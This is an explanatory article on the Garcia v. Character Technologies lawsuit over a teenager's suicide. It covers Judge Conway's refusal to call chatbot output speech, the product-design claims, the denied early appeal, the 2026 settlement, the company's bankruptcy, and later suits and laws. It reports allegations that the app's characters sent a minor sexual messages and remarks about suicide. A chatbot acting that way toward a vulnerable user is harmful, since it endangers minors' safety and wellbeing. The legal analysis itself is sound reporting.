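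Garcia dropped Alphabet from the case. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia's lawyers time to gather evidence on that question and let the two men raise it again after 90 days.

### Did the judge rule that chatbot output is not speech?

Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could base its First Amendment defense on its users' right to receive what the characters write. The Supreme Court once similarly let a beer seller challenge a law that stopped young men from buying its beer.

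The company still had to persuade Conway that the characters' output was speech. It compared them to characters in video games, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2011 that the First Amendment protects video games. Conway answered that a resemblance was not enough. The Supreme Court had protected games because they communicate ideas through devices such as dialogue and plot, and she wanted to know how a large language model (LLM) does the same. "Defendants fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," she wrote.

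Conway found some guidance in a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about how social media sites remove posts. Barrett reasoned that when a site's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a choice made by people. But if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it determine what is hateful, it is less clear that any person has chosen to exclude a point of view. Conway thought Character.AI's output seemed more like that of the AI tool.

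She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and her heading for the passage adds "at this stage". The company could have argued again that the output was speech once both sides had gathered evidence.

Legal Insurrection's *Judge Rules that AI Chatbots Are Not Covered by First Amendment* (2025) makes the mistake in its headline, though the article itself quotes the words "not prepared to hold". Tiku and Sands (2025) correctly reported in The Washington Post that Conway was not ready to rule on the question. Lawyers also blurred the difference in a June 2025 brief for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. FIRE (2025) described a "refusal to hold" that the output was speech, but warned in a later heading about "holding that LLM output is not speech".

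Conway said in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights. She cited a 1983 decision about a talking cat named Blackie, as Garcia's lawyers had. The National Constitution Center's *lawsuit analyzes first amendment protection for ai chatbots in civil case* quotes the decision's remark that Blackie "can clearly speak for himself". But the defendants had never claimed that the bot had rights of its own.

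### Why this suit survived when earlier ones failed

Families had been losing similar cases for decades. Barron recalls parents who sued Ozzy Osbourne over the song "Suicide Solution", the maker of Dungeons & Dragons, and the maker of the video game Mortal Kombat, blaming each work for a death. In 1979 a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had addicted a minor and led him to copy it. Judges in such cases generally held that words and ideas are not products. They also feared that broadcasters and musicians would avoid anything controversial if they had to pay damages for an audience member's reaction.

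Conway accepted that ideas and words are not products, but she distinguished them from the software that delivers them. She drew on a 2022 Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app had distracted the driver. That court treated the app as a product because the complaint was about how it worked, not any idea it expressed.

Garcia objected to the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide. She also complained about the app's design, saying that it did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway let the product claims go ahead so far as they concerned those design choices. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of the alleged defects.

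Under this limit of Conway's, a message telling Sewell to die would not have made the app a defective product, because the message would have been an idea the bot expressed. Garcia's lawyers would have had to show that a design fault, such as the lack of an age check, led to his death. They could still have used the messages to help show what the design had allowed, and the limit did not apply to negligence.

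Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical". He argues that design is part of how a developer expresses itself, and that nobody can discuss a fault in a chat app without discussing the chats. He is right that some features are hard to classify. Human mannerisms, for example, are a design choice, but they reach the user as words. An age check is easier to separate from the chats, since it works the same way whatever the characters write. Goldman responded in May 2025 that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online at all. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later, when it upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

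### The argument over speech

Critics objected most to the speech ruling. Goldman argued that stringing words together is speech. He partly blamed the defendants, who relied on their users' right to receive the output and so avoided saying who had created it. He thought this gave up some of their best arguments. FIRE argued that the output expresses both the developer and the user, because the developer chooses the training material and adjusts the model to produce the kind of reply it wants, and the user steers the conversation.

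The critics also worried about what governments could do if AI output were not protected as speech. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told Barron that a law forbidding AI to produce criticism of the government would plainly interfere with his right to read it. FIRE added that people were already suing AI companies for defamation, a claim that makes sense only if a chatbot's output is speech.

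Garcia's lawyers replied that words are speech only if a person means to communicate something by them. They argued that when courts extended protection to films and games, someone was always expressing an idea through the new technology. Conway agreed with the company that Garcia's test was made for conduct, such as burning a flag, but she held that speech, like conduct, has to be expressive.

Two scholars who spoke to Barron were firmer. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, called the company's argument "absurd" because a character's replies are mathematical probabilities turned into text, with no expressive act behind them. Lawrence Solum, who wrote about free-speech rights for AI as early as 1992, said that chatbots lack the consciousness and autonomy that expressive speech requires. The answer to both from the company's lawyer, Jonathan Blavin,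 was that the First Amendment protects speech and not only speakers, and that people may read the works of dead authors, who have no rights.

Blavin's example is weaker than it looks, because a dead author once meant something by the words. But Vallor and Solum do not address Volokh's example of a law against criticizing the government, which would harm readers whether or not the software meant anything. The critics probably have the stronger argument about the word "speech". Winning that argument would not have settled Garcia's case, because people can be liable for some speech, including defamation, and a claim about missing age checks may not depend on what the characters wrote.

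The law professor Jane Bambauer takes a similar position in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. She thinks chatbot output is obviously speech, and points out that Conway referred to "expressions within the app" a few pages after declining to call the output speech. But she thinks the product ruling is correct, because it is limited to the app's features and so avoids the defense that media companies usually raise.

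### The failed attempt at an early appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a disputed question of law if the answer controls the case and could shorten it. Character Technologies asked Conway to allow one in June 2025. FIRE supported the request, arguing that the first rulings on a new technology often set the law for decades. Two digital rights groups, CDT and EFF, also supported it in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

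Sewell's family opposed it. Mealey's *Family* (2025) quotes their argument that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but that answering them early would do little to move the case along.

In July, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she said that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations to review the ruling. The first reason suggests that she did not regard the speech question as decisive. Her refusal meant that no higher court would consider that question before a trial, which she set for November 2026.

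### The settlement and the bankruptcy

The trial never took place. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle after mediation. KEYT, a California television station, reported that the agreement covered the company, both founders and Google, and that the same defendants had settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court closed Garcia's case. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case.

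The parties did not publish the settlement terms. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records, in two entries from February, a dispute over legal fees that soon followed. An Orlando law firm asked the court for a share of the settlement and complained that nobody had told it about the deal. A former attorney called the firm's claims "baseless", and a judge ordered the firm to produce documents to support them.

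According to Moen's summary of court filings, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), Garcia's side dismissed the case with prejudice on 15 October 2026, so they cannot bring the same claims again. Their notice said they had received all the necessary court approvals. A filing in the New York case describes a "global settlement" with many claimants. A California probate court approved it in July, and a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October.

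Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, one day after the referee's approval and three days before the dismissal. It filed under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts. The approvals explain the timing of the dismissal better than the bankruptcy does. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) points to serious trouble with revenue in addition to the lawsuits.

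A settlement is neither a verdict nor an admission of liability. Companies settle strong claims because they expect to lose, and weak ones to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Without the terms, nobody outside the case can tell which kind this was. Moen, writing on 25 October 2026, found no case where a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

### What changed afterward

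Conway's order does not bind other courts, because only appeals courts make rulings that lower courts must follow. Other judges may find it persuasive, and it still drew criticism in March 2026, when TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* disputed her line about words strung together.

Later plaintiffs have brought similar claims, though not necessarily because of hers. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court and claimed, among other things, that ChatGPT was a defective product. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) counted six suits by families against Character.AI and OpenAI by mid-October. In November 2026, Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* described a product liability suit by a North Carolina couple over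 Google's Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter had used on a school laptop.

States have mostly relied on consumer protection law, which lets them challenge a company's practices without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and according to Moen, at least six more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Courts have not yet ruled in any of the suits against OpenAI.

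Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025, while Garcia's suit was pending. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure on Character.AI, but the change does not show that the company accepted her account of her son's death.

Garcia also publicly supported a California bill on companion chatbots. The legislature passed it a few days before she testified to the US Senate subcommittee, and the governor signed it in October 2025. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to software. People injured by a violation can sue under the law without first persuading a judge that a chatbot is a product.
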